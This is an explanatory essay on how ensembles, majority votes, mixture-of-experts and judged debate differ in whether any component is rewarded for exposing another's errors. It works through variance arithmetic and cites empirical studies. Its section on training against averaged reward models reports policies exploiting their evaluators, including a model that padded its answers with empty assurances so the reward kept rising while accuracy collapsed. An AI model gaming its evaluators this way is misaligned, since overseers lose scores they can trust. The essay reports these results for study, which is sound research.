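# Redundancy and Opposition in AI Systems: Why Ensembles, Mixture-of-Experts Models and Majority Votes Do Not Argue Against Their Own Conclusions

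## Two ways of using several components, and how they are confused

Many AI systems combine several parts to produce a single result. A developer may average the outputs of separately trained models, ask the same model a question many times and keep the most common answer, or have several models read and revise one another's work. Large models also often divide their computation among small subnetworks called experts. These arrangements add reliability or capacity. In most of them, every part works toward the same result, and no part is rewarded if that result turns out to be wrong. A smaller group of systems, of which debate before a judge is the best known, rewards one part for exposing another's mistakes. People describe both groups in similar terms, which makes it easy to assume that any system with many parts checks itself.

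An invented case makes the difference concrete. An engineer asks a model whether the design of a two-lane road bridge is safe. A load table in the file lists 40 tonnes of traffic per lane, so the bridge has to carry 80 tonnes, and its beams can carry only 60. The model takes the 40 tonnes for the load on the whole bridge, compares it with 60 and concludes that the design is safe. The rest of its reasoning is sound. Four possible additions would treat this mistake differently:

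- Five more answers from the same model would outvote the mistake if it was a slip of one run, and would repeat it if the layout of the table misleads the model every time.
- A second model from another company would help to the extent that it reads such tables differently.
- An expert layer would pass the words of the table through different subnetworks on the way to the answer, and none of them would ever handle the claim that the bridge is safe.
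- A paid opponent, meaning a component that earns reward when a judge rejects the answer "safe", would have a reason to search the file until it came to the words "per lane", and also a reason to allege a fault if the bridge were sound.

### Components, rewards and errors

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and usually picks one partly by chance, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Each answer is called a sample. In training by reward, developers score a model's outputs and adjust its internal numbers so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Saying that a model "gains" from something is shorthand for this process and doesn't imply that the model wants anything. The score often comes from a judge, the person or model that decides whether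 to accept an answer.

Redundancy means that several components do the same task toward the same goal, so that the others can compensate if one fails. Opposition means that at least one component is rewarded when another component's conclusion is shown to be wrong. An independent check falls between the two, because it tests an answer but gets no extra reward for finding it wrong. For example, a reviewer rewarded for accurate verdicts does as well by confirming that a bridge is sound as by rejecting an unsound one.

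*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the plainest case of opposition. Two agents answer the same question and take turns making short statements, a human judge picks the winner, and whatever one agent gains the other loses. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a looser form, in which several critics read one model's answer and each either flags it or abstains. Enough flags trigger an outside procedure that settles the matter. A good reward rule in this scheme credits flags that contribute to a correct verdict and penalizes false alarms, so a critic is rewarded for helping expose the other model's mistakes but not for every rejection.

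The type of error determines which of these arrangements helps. Scattered errors differ from one sample or model to the next, so they tend to cancel when a system combines the outputs, while systematic errors recur in the same direction and remain. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a scattered error in which a model, given identical instructions, sometimes correctly names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRASG12 "C" and sometimes incorrectly names it as KRASG12 "D". Their method draws several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. They acknowledge that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

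*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent only if a model's default answer and fifteen further samples all mean the same thing. As Qwen and Llama models increased in size, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. A detector that relies on differences between samples did about as well as guessing at identifying self-consistent errors.

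The systematic share of error can be very large. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million rough estimates of quantities from 15 open models. They split each error into a part common to all of a model's samples on that question and a part specific to the sample. The common part made up a median of 91% of the variance in error across questions. More reasoning does not necessarily make the remaining errors more varied. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning mode on and off in otherwise unchanged models. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on.

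An error is systematic only relative to some pool of answers. If the bridge table misleads one model every time but no others, the error is systematic among that model's samples but not across models. Much of the disagreement about the value of variety is about how often this happens.

### Three questions that sort a design

Three questions place most designs, whatever their makers call them:

1. What earns each component its reward?
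2. Does any component see the finished conclusion?
3. Does any component gain if the judge rejects that conclusion?

Applied to the bridge, they give the following answers.

| Addition | What earns reward | Sees "the bridge is safe"? | Gains from its rejection? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five more samples and a vote | Right answers | No | No | Redundancy |
| A second model answering alongside | Right answers | No | No | Redundancy |
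| An expert layer | Good predictions by the whole network | No | No | Added capacity |
| Models that discuss and revise | Right answers | Yes | No | Redundancy, with communication |
| A reviewer | Accurate verdicts | Yes | No | Independent check |
| A paid opponent | The judge's rejection | Yes | Yes | Opposition |

Models are usually rewarded during training, not for the answers they give in daily use. The first and third questions are therefore about how developers trained a component, and reading its instructions will not settle them. To be effective, an opponent needs access to the load table and a judge able to follow its point, as well as a reward for rejection.

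### A shared vocabulary

All these systems look alike from outside because they have many parts that often disagree visibly. Visible disagreement is a poor guide to its cause, however. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) studied committees of two or three models discussing 50 opinion questions, with each member instructed at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the committee, 71 to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the other member under friendly instructions, and 10 to 19% did under hostile ones. Yet in every committee, members ended on the option they had started with in more than 90% of comparisons. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could not measure whether hostility was useful. It shows that a line in the instructions can change how much disagreement a reader sees without changing any component's reward.

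The word "debate" causes the most confusion. Irving and colleagues used it for a contest before a judge. Five years later, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) applied it to copies of a model that discuss their answers to reach a common one. That usage has spread. *Debate or Vote* (2025), for example, defines multi-agent debate as "a collaborative framework" that typically ends in a vote. Some writers distinguish the two meanings. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, separate debate before a judge from methods that use round-robin discussion and majority voting, and Qian separates debate for oversight from debate for producing answers. Quanta Magazine made the same distinction for general readers when it contrasted copies that converge on an answer with debaters who try to convince a judge.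 Others treat the two as one line of research. Duke University's *using an ai council to improve reasoning verification and decision making* (2026) describes the judged contest and then presents converging discussion as "more recent work" of the same kind.

The label can mislead even within judged debate. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic reads a proposed answer and can agree or disagree with it. They describe the critic as closer to a verifier than to an advocate, and by the definitions above it is an independent check.

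The words "expert" and "competition" come from another tradition. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, built a system of several "expert" networks that "compete to learn the training patterns". For each training example, the expert whose output was closest to the target tended to receive most of the correction, so it improved on that kind of example and won more of them. In one task, a simple network took over locating objects in an image while a larger one took over identifying them. The experts competed over which cases each would handle, and none was rewarded for showing that another had located an object wrongly. Modern mixture-of-experts models inherit the name, which is now also used more loosely. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reports that businesses run "mixture-of-experts" panels of judges, in which whole models with no expert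 layer in common grade outputs. Ding argues that such panels rest on the assumption that agreement indicates correctness.

An AI system called a "council" may involve no deliberation. Microsoft's Copilot assistant has a Model Council feature that sends one question to GPT and Claude models in parallel, keeps both reports, and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge. This is redundancy, with the disagreements left visible to the user. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) describes a companion feature called Critique, which provides an independent check by having Claude review a draft by OpenAI's model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "LLM Council", described in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), combines redundancy with checking. Several models answer, then review and rank one another's answers, and a "chairman" model writes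 the final response.

Finally, "adversarial" may refer to a reward or only to an instruction. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) used Claude to propose results in economic theory and instructed OpenAI's Codex to break them. This exposed three false claims that a single confident pass would have presented as theorems. Codex gained nothing by succeeding, so this too was an independent check, though its instructions were hostile. The paper notes that one example does not show how often this works.

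### Whether variety is already scrutiny

Some researchers would say that the distinction matters less than it seems, because components that differ enough will expose one another's mistakes without being rewarded for it. This idea has a respectable theoretical basis in the Hong-Page model, which *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes. In the model, problem solvers with different search habits take turns improving a solution, each starting from the best point the previous one reached. Teams of middling but varied solvers can outperform more uniform teams of top performers, because one solver can improve a solution on which another is stuck.

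Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, make the case most strongly for language models. They argue that a confidently wrong model gives no sign of its error, so the warning has to come from outside. In their method, a second model reads the first model's answer, and they measure how improbable each token is under the second model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this measure was higher for the wrong answer in about 73% of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model had no training in finding errors, and it did not have to be much more capable than the first, since the size of the gap in ability made no detectable difference on that test. Tan and colleagues add that self-consistent errors are often specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the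 same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Conflict can arise even when training does not reward it. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with that of ordinary models on 8,262 problems, and found far more questioning and shifting of perspective, and more conflict between viewpoints. In separate experiments, models rewarded only for accuracy and correct formatting began to question themselves and change perspective. This is good evidence that self-criticism can grow out of a shared goal, but such training requires a known right answer, which the engineer with the bridge lacks.

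Other measurements suggest that the available models vary less than their number implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

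The 87% and Tan's 9.6% conflict less than they appear to. The Colombian figure covers only models that had already failed, choosing from a fixed list of options, while Tan's covers every question on which the first model erred consistently. The Llama model was also five times the size of the Qwen model, so it may have known more of the answers. Variety also differs greatly from pair to pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them erred. For four pairs on graduate-level science questions, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. A panel of models from several companies may therefore be varied or nearly uniform, and its variety has to be measured.

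The encouraging and discouraging results also differ in whether one component examines another's answer. In Gorbett and Jana's work, the second model reads the first one's finished answer, whereas the members of the Colombian panel answered separately and voted. Some of the apparent benefit of variety may therefore come from having any component examine the conclusion at all, and comparing votes with debates cannot separate the two effects.

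An experiment could settle the question by having every checker read the finished answer and varying two things independently: whether the checker is a copy of the original model or a different one, and whether training rewarded it for accurate verdicts or for rejections that a judge upholds. The experimenters would need to know the correct answers, keep them from the judge, and give each checker the same amount of computation. The most informative cases would be the errors that all the models share. If different models rewarded for accuracy catch as many of those errors as models rewarded for upheld rejections, then variety and careful reading are enough. If a copy of the original model starts to catch them once it is rewarded for upheld rejections, then the incentive has an effect that variety cannot provide. The score would also have to count the correct answers that each checker rejects,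 because a checker that rejects everything catches every error.

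## Averaging the outputs of several models

An ensemble is the plainest form of redundancy, because its members never communicate and a little algebra gives the effect of combining them. Building one takes four steps:

1. Choose a task with a numerical output, such as the load on a bridge in tonnes or the quality of an answer on a fixed scale.
2. Train several models on it separately, changing something each time. This may be the seed (the random numbers that set a network's starting state and the order of its training examples) or the examples themselves.
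3. Give every finished model the same new input.
4. Average the outputs.

In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995), Krogh and Vedelsby made their networks differ by holding back a different part of the data from each one. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023), Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues note that resampling the data does little for deep neural networks, whose developers usually rely on different random seeds.

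### Which errors an average removes

A model trained many times can give different answers to the same question. The bias, b, is the gap between the average answer and the truth. The variance, s², is the average squared distance of the answers from their average. A single model has an expected squared error of b² + s².

Now average n models that have the same bias and variance. Let r be the correlation between the random parts of any two members' errors, which is 0 if those parts are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the summed errors contains one term of s² for each of the n members, and one term of r·s² for each of the n(n − 1) ways of pairing a member with a different one. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

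variance of the average = [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding members shrinks the term containing n toward zero, leaving r·s². The bias doesn't shrink, because the average of several numbers that are each too high by b is also too high by b.

If each model has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, and the correlation between any two models is 0.5, a single model has an expected squared error of 3² + 4 = 13. Averaging ten models reduces it to 9 + 4(0.5 + 0.05) = 11.2, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 11. The table gives the expected squared error for other correlations, with the same bias and variance.

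| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 12.64 |
| 100 | 9.04 | 11.02 | 12.6 |
| Unlimited | 9 | 11 | 12.6 |

Averaging two models with uncorrelated errors works as well as averaging an unlimited number whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. However, most of the error in this example is bias, which averaging does not reduce even when the models' errors are uncorrelated.

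In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) derive the same formula for groups of AI judges, treating each judge's error as a shared component plus an individual one. In the example, each component has a variance of 2, and only the individual one averages out. If the developer trained ten new models on fresh data, the bias would return and the shared component would take a different value. But for an engineer who has only these ten models, both are systematic errors.

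The calculation assumes that all members are biased in the same direction. *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) gives the general rule that an ensemble's bias is the average of its members' biases. The biases of a model that reads 3 too high and another that reads 3 too low would therefore cancel out. This is a good reason to combine models of different kinds, but it helps only if their biases point in different directions, which the outputs alone cannot establish. The same arithmetic applies to financial portfolios, and the paper traces an equivalent formula to work by Markowitz in 1952.

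### Disagreement that contests nothing

The variance formula describes what to expect over many training runs. Krogh and Vedelsby found an identity that holds exactly for any single question:

squared error of the average = members' mean squared error − their spread

The spread, which they call the ambiguity, is the mean squared difference between the members' outputs and the average output. The identity follows from writing each member's error as its output's difference from the average output plus the error of the average output, then squaring and taking the mean over members. The cross terms vanish because differences from an average sum to zero.

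Suppose the true value is 10 and three models output 12, 14 and 16. Their squared errors are 4, 16 and 36, with a mean of 18.67. The average output is 14, and the spread around it is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. The squared error of the average is 16, which equals 18.67 − 2.67.

Because the spread is never negative, the average's squared error can't exceed the mean of its members' squared errors, but it can be much larger than the best member's. Here the model that output 12 has a squared error of only 4, but there is no way to tell from the three numbers alone that it is the one to trust.

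The spread is calculated from the models' outputs alone, without the true value. If the true value had been 14, the same three outputs would have had the same spread, and their average would have been exactly right. The members' average squared error is always at least as large as the spread, but as Krogh and Vedelsby point out, a small spread does not guarantee a small error. If three models misread the load table for the bridge and estimate 39, 40 and 41 tonnes when the true load is 80, their spread is 0.67 and the squared error of their average is 1,600.

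This kind of disagreement can still help identify where more information would be useful. In one of Krogh and Vedelsby's experiments, five networks learned a simple square-wave function from examples added one at a time. At each step, the researchers drew 800 random inputs, found the one on which the networks disagreed most, and supplied its true value. The resulting ensembles were significantly more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen examples. The networks were corrected by the true values, which their disagreement had only helped select.

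Readings from three thermometers in one room also have a spread, though no thermometer checks another's reading. An ensemble is similar, since every output is final before anyone computes the average. The model that output 12 has not found a fault in 14 or 16. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend the identity to several other measures of error, including the one developers most often use to train classifiers. The diversity term again doesn't depend on the right answer. They warn that the popular analogy with human committees has limits, and they argue against maximizing diversity for its own sake, because members that differ more may be individually worse.

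### Rewarding members for being different

Krogh and Vedelsby concluded from their identity, "We want the networks to disagree!" Negative correlation learning rewards such disagreement directly, which makes it the hardest case for the claim that ensembles contain no opposition. Liu and Yao's *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999) describes the method, which trains all the networks at once and adds a term to each network's error that decreases as its output moves away from the group's average.

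Brown and colleagues set out the resulting training rule. If a member outputs x, the group's average is m and the true value is t, training lowers the member's output in proportion to

(x − t) − λ(x − m)

where λ sets the strength of the reward for differing. With λ at 0, each member moves toward the truth on its own. With λ at 1, the member's own output drops out of the expression and leaves m − t, the error of the group.

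For the outputs 12, 14 and 16 and a true value of 10, the corrections have the following sizes, all of them downward:

| Strength λ | Member at 12 | Member at 14 | Member at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the outputs could move freely, training at full strength would stop at 8, 10 and 12. The average would be right because the errors of the first and last members would cancel. The member at 8 would have moved past the true value to offset the member at 12. This fits well with Liu and Yao's description of the aim as "specialization and cooperation".

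The reward for differing does not depend on the true value, so it is the same whether the group is right or wrong. It also does not outweigh the common goal. Brown and colleagues show that the method amounts to minimizing the members' mean squared error minus a fraction of their spread. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, that quantity is a weighted mixture of the members' own errors and the error of their average. For any fraction between 0 and 1, both parts of the mixture get worse as errors grow, so no member gains when the group's answer is wrong. The training program computes the group's average, but the networks are never given it to examine. Each network outputs only its own estimate of the load, not a reason to doubt the group's estimate.

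Boosting, an older method, comes close to criticism in a different way. It builds an ensemble one model at a time, with each new model concentrating on the examples that earlier models got wrong. But the algorithm identifies those mistakes using the known answers in the training data, and it trains the new model to compensate for them.

Brown and colleagues recommend tuning the strength of the reward for differing to each problem, and report significant improvements over simple ensembles when it is well chosen. At full strength, the networks learn to minimize only the error of their combined output, which can reduce accuracy. Jeffares and colleagues compared this joint training with separate training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that separate training gave higher accuracy for all eight network designs. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.10% accuracy when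 trained separately and 62.74% when trained jointly. For SqueezeNet, a smaller design, the figures were 56.25% and 42.69%.

"Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion" attributes the failure to an effect in which models shift their outputs in opposite directions, which makes the group look more diverse without changing its average. The apparent diversity can grow greatly this way, since outputs of −90, 10 and 110 have the same average as 8, 10 and 12. The shifts cancel on the training examples but not reliably on new ones. Rewarding disagreement therefore added differences that carried no information, and the ensemble became less accurate.

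### The "adversarial" in adversarial ensembles

Research on adversarial ensembles deals with adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, that someone has altered slightly so that a model will misclassify them. Tramèr, Kurakin and Papernot (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, used other models to generate difficult training examples. They altered images to fool those models and added them to the training data of the model they wanted to protect. The model became more robust to attacks by people without access to its internals, and their best version won the first round of a 2017 competition on such defences.

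An ensemble may also need protection against inputs altered to fool it. An alteration that fools one network often fools another, which would make an ensemble nearly as vulnerable as a single model. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) trains the members to differ in a way that makes an alteration that fools one less likely to fool the others. *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* shows that robustness depends on how much the members' predictions differ, how differently the members respond to small changes in the input, and how these two kinds of difference interact.

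The opponent in this research is the attacker, who is outside the ensemble and chooses the input. The ensemble's members are all trained to predict the correct label. In the bridge example, nobody has tampered with the file, and training against tampered files would not train any model to look for the words "per lane".

### Training a model against an averaged score

When developers use an ensemble to score answers during training, those answers can come to exploit the ensemble's errors, unlike the inputs discussed so far. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how highly people would rate a new one. Developers then train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because training rewards high scores whether or not the answers deserve them, it can lead the policy to answers that the reward model overrates.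 An average of several reward models should be harder to exploit, provided they overrate different answers.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reported encouraging results. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, identical except for their seeds. In one condition they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then selected the best-scoring answer from as many as 12,500 candidates, combining the five scores by one of three rules:

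- the mean of the five
- the lowest of the five
- the mean minus a penalty for variance among the five

All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, however, selecting heavily by the mean score eventually produced answers that the large model rated lower, even as the mean score kept rising. The two more cautious rules avoided this decline. When the researchers trained the policy by reinforcement learning instead of selecting among finished answers, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for straying from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced performance.

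Using the lowest score is like giving every reward model a veto. No model is rewarded for vetoing an answer, so the rule catches an overrated answer only if at least one model happens to score it correctly.

In a less optimistic study, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used preferences from human raters to compare reward models that shared a base model with ones that did not. They trained five base models from scratch on general text with different seeds, then trained each of them five times on the preference data. For summaries of Reddit posts, they selected the best of several candidates and measured how often a larger reward model scored it higher than an answer from the original policy. The rate was 85.3% when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with an average of five that shared a base model, and 90% with an average of five that had separate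 base models. As the variance formula predicts, reward models with less in common gained more from averaging.

Some errors survived even in the most varied ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a policy trained as a helpful assistant came to write about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was rewarded for quality, and lost their numbers when it was rewarded for factual accuracy. In each case, every reward model in the ensemble gave the changed outputs higher scores. The researchers suggest that training moved the policy's outputs far from the reward models' training data, where all the models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Their scores differ little there, so subtracting the spread does little to correct the error. The cautious rules performed about the same as the mean.

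The amount of searching matters as well as the quality of the judge. Afrin and Shihab consider a system that generates K candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If v is the variance of the averaged score's error and large errors are suitably rare, they prove that the winner's score overstates its quality by at most

√(2v·ln K)

in expectation, plus any constant error that affects all answers to that prompt equally. A constant error is harmless for selection, because it doesn't change which answer wins. Errors that depend on the answer are the ones that searching can exploit.

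In the earlier example, with normally distributed errors, the ceiling is about 5.3 for a single judge with a variance of 4 and 32 candidates. Averaging an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.5 lowers the variance to 2, but the ceiling returns to about 5.3 once the system generates 1,024 candidates. These figures are upper limits, not forecasts, but they show how searching through more candidates can offset the protection that averaging provides.

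Afrin and Shihab also tested five real judges on 320 grade-school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers to each from a very small model. The average of all five judges overstated the quality of the chosen answers less than single judges did, and chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often. No other way of combining the scores reliably chose correct answers more often than the plain average. On the problems kept for testing, the average of five chose a correct answer only 10% of the time, and chose a wrong answer on a further 27% even though a correct one was available. In a related test, four judges reduced variance by only about as much as 1.5 independent judges would have.

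Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics without giving it or its evaluator the answers. The reward was the probability that the evaluator would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" When the model served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled up with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Judges from different companies might be expected to do better.

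The researchers then averaged the outputs of four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before, because the policy had found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. One of the four was a copy of the model in training, so the group was less independent than it could have been, but the other three did not prevent the collapse.

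A small amount of outside information was far more effective. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer in 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The evaluator gained nothing from rejecting an answer in any version of the experiment, so this didn't involve opposition.

Afrin and Shihab prove why such a reference is necessary. Suppose every judge overrates a certain style of answer by the same amount. The scores would be identical if answers in that style really were that much better, so the scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Known correct answers can distinguish them, but few tasks outside mathematics and programming have such answers. Using another judge as the reference is an imperfect substitute, because its errors look exactly like an error that all the other judges share. When Afrin and Shihab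 compared two judges from different model families as references, the correlation between their rankings was 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

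## Sampling one model many times and taking the majority answer

Averaging needs several trained models and a numerical output. Self-consistency needs neither, because it samples one language model repeatedly and keeps the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it as a procedure with three steps:

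1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before its answer.
2. Sample many responses to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
3. Extract the final answer from each response, ignore the reasoning, and return the answer that occurs most often.

The method assumes that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out how far apart the stops are. When Google's PaLM-540B always took the most probable next token, it left out the second stop and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25, through different reasoning.

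With 40 samples per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The weakest model in the study gained only 3.2 points. Weighting each vote by the response's length-adjusted probability made almost no difference, because these probabilities were similar for right and wrong responses. Weighting by the unadjusted probability gave an accuracy of only 59.9%. Wang and colleagues call the method a "self-ensemble". It works only where a program can tell that two answers match, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters better than essays.

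### What temperature changes and what it leaves fixed

The randomness in the second step depends on a setting called the temperature, T. For each new token, the program raises every candidate's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches 0, the chance that the program picks the most probable token approaches 1. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model.

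A higher temperature can lead the model through different reasoning and change how often each final answer occurs. It does not change the prompt, what the model learned in training, or the ranking of candidate tokens at any given step. In the bridge example, every sample comes from the same network processing the same load table, so a higher temperature adds no information about the bridge. Once the temperature is set, every sample is an independent draw from one distribution over answers.

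As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the model, so the vote settles on the most probable answer, even if it is wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this in *When More Sampling Hurts*. They also show that when the most probable answer is wrong but the right one has some chance of appearing, taking more samples moves the probability that at least one sample is right toward 1 and the probability that the vote is right toward 0.

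They measured both on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The majority answer's accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and barely changed after that, although at least one of the 256 samples was right on 88% of the problems.

### Condorcet's theorem and a mixed test

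The usual argument for majority votes goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, his theorem of 1785 makes three assumptions:

- There are two possible answers, one of which is correct.
- Every voter has the same probability p of being correct, and p is greater than 1/2.
- Whether one voter is correct is independent of whether the others are.

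Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises with each increase in the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. For 11 voters, it is the sum of

C(11, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ

over k from 6 to 11, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are correct. An accuracy of 0.6 becomes about 0.75. If p is below 1/2, the same arithmetic works in reverse, and an accuracy of 0.4 becomes about 0.25.

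A model's accuracy on a test is an average over questions, and Condorcet's theorem does not apply to that average. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and each sample is right with probability 0.9 on half of them and 0.3 on the other half. With one sample per question, the model's average accuracy is 0.60. The last column of the table gives the accuracy the theorem would predict if p were 0.6 on every question.

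| Votes | Easier half | Harder half | Whole test | Prediction if p = 0.6 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 0.9997 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Taking a majority vote over eleven samples lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.54, even though single samples are right more than half the time on average. Voting can add little on the easier questions, where single samples already score well, and it removes most of the score that a single sample would have earned on the harder ones.

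Which of the two assumptions fails here depends on whether we consider the whole test or a single question. Over the whole test, the average voter is competent, but the votes are not independent. If one sample is right, the question is probably easy, and a second sample is right with probability 0.75. If the first is wrong, that probability is 0.375. On any single question the samples are independent, but on half of the questions they are not competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension in jury theorems. Votes become independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences all of them, such as shared evidence, and some of that evidence will mislead most voters.

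Bay and Yearick found the same pattern in real samples. Across five separate sampling sessions, a problem's success rate varied little more than chance would produce. The samples for a given problem therefore behaved almost exactly like independent draws. Many of them still shared an error because they came from the same model working on the same problem.

### When the right answer wins with less than half the votes

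With more than two possible answers, a vote can be right even when most samples are wrong, as long as the wrong samples are spread across different answers. In Bay and Yearick's data, more than half the samples were right on only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%.

The wording of the question can therefore decide the outcome. Suppose 40% of samples correctly find that the bridge must carry 80 tonnes, and the rest divide equally among 20, 30, 40, 45 and 50 tonnes. A vote on the load returns 80, because each wrong figure gets only 12% of the votes. But the beams can carry 60 tonnes, so all five wrong figures lead to the verdict "safe", which wins a vote on the verdict with 60%. The reasoning is the same in both votes, but the wrong answers agree only in the second.

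Multiple-choice tests also force wrong answers to coincide, because there are only a few to choose from. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because most of the losses were small and a few gains were very large. If a single sample has a 20% chance of being right, voting can lower that chance by at most 20 points, but if the right answer is the most common one at 40%, voting can raise it by up to 60.

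Agreement among samples is a reasonable sign of correctness on questions that suit the model, but a poor one on questions well beyond it. Wang and colleagues found that agreement tracked accuracy closely on grade-school problems. It was much less useful on GPQA Diamond. Even where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, the latter barely better than guessing.

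In a larger experiment, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, used the small model Qwen3-1.7B to generate 128 samples for each of 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question. They divided the samples into 16 groups and gave each group one vote. The majority scored 40.7%, compared with 35.8% for the best single group. A more elaborate rule, which moved weight from groups whose samples disagreed to groups with similar reasoning, scored 42.2%. It recovered some correct minority answers without using known answers or rewarding dissent. No rule for choosing among the 16 votes could have exceeded 44.7%, because no group had voted for the right answer on the remaining questions.

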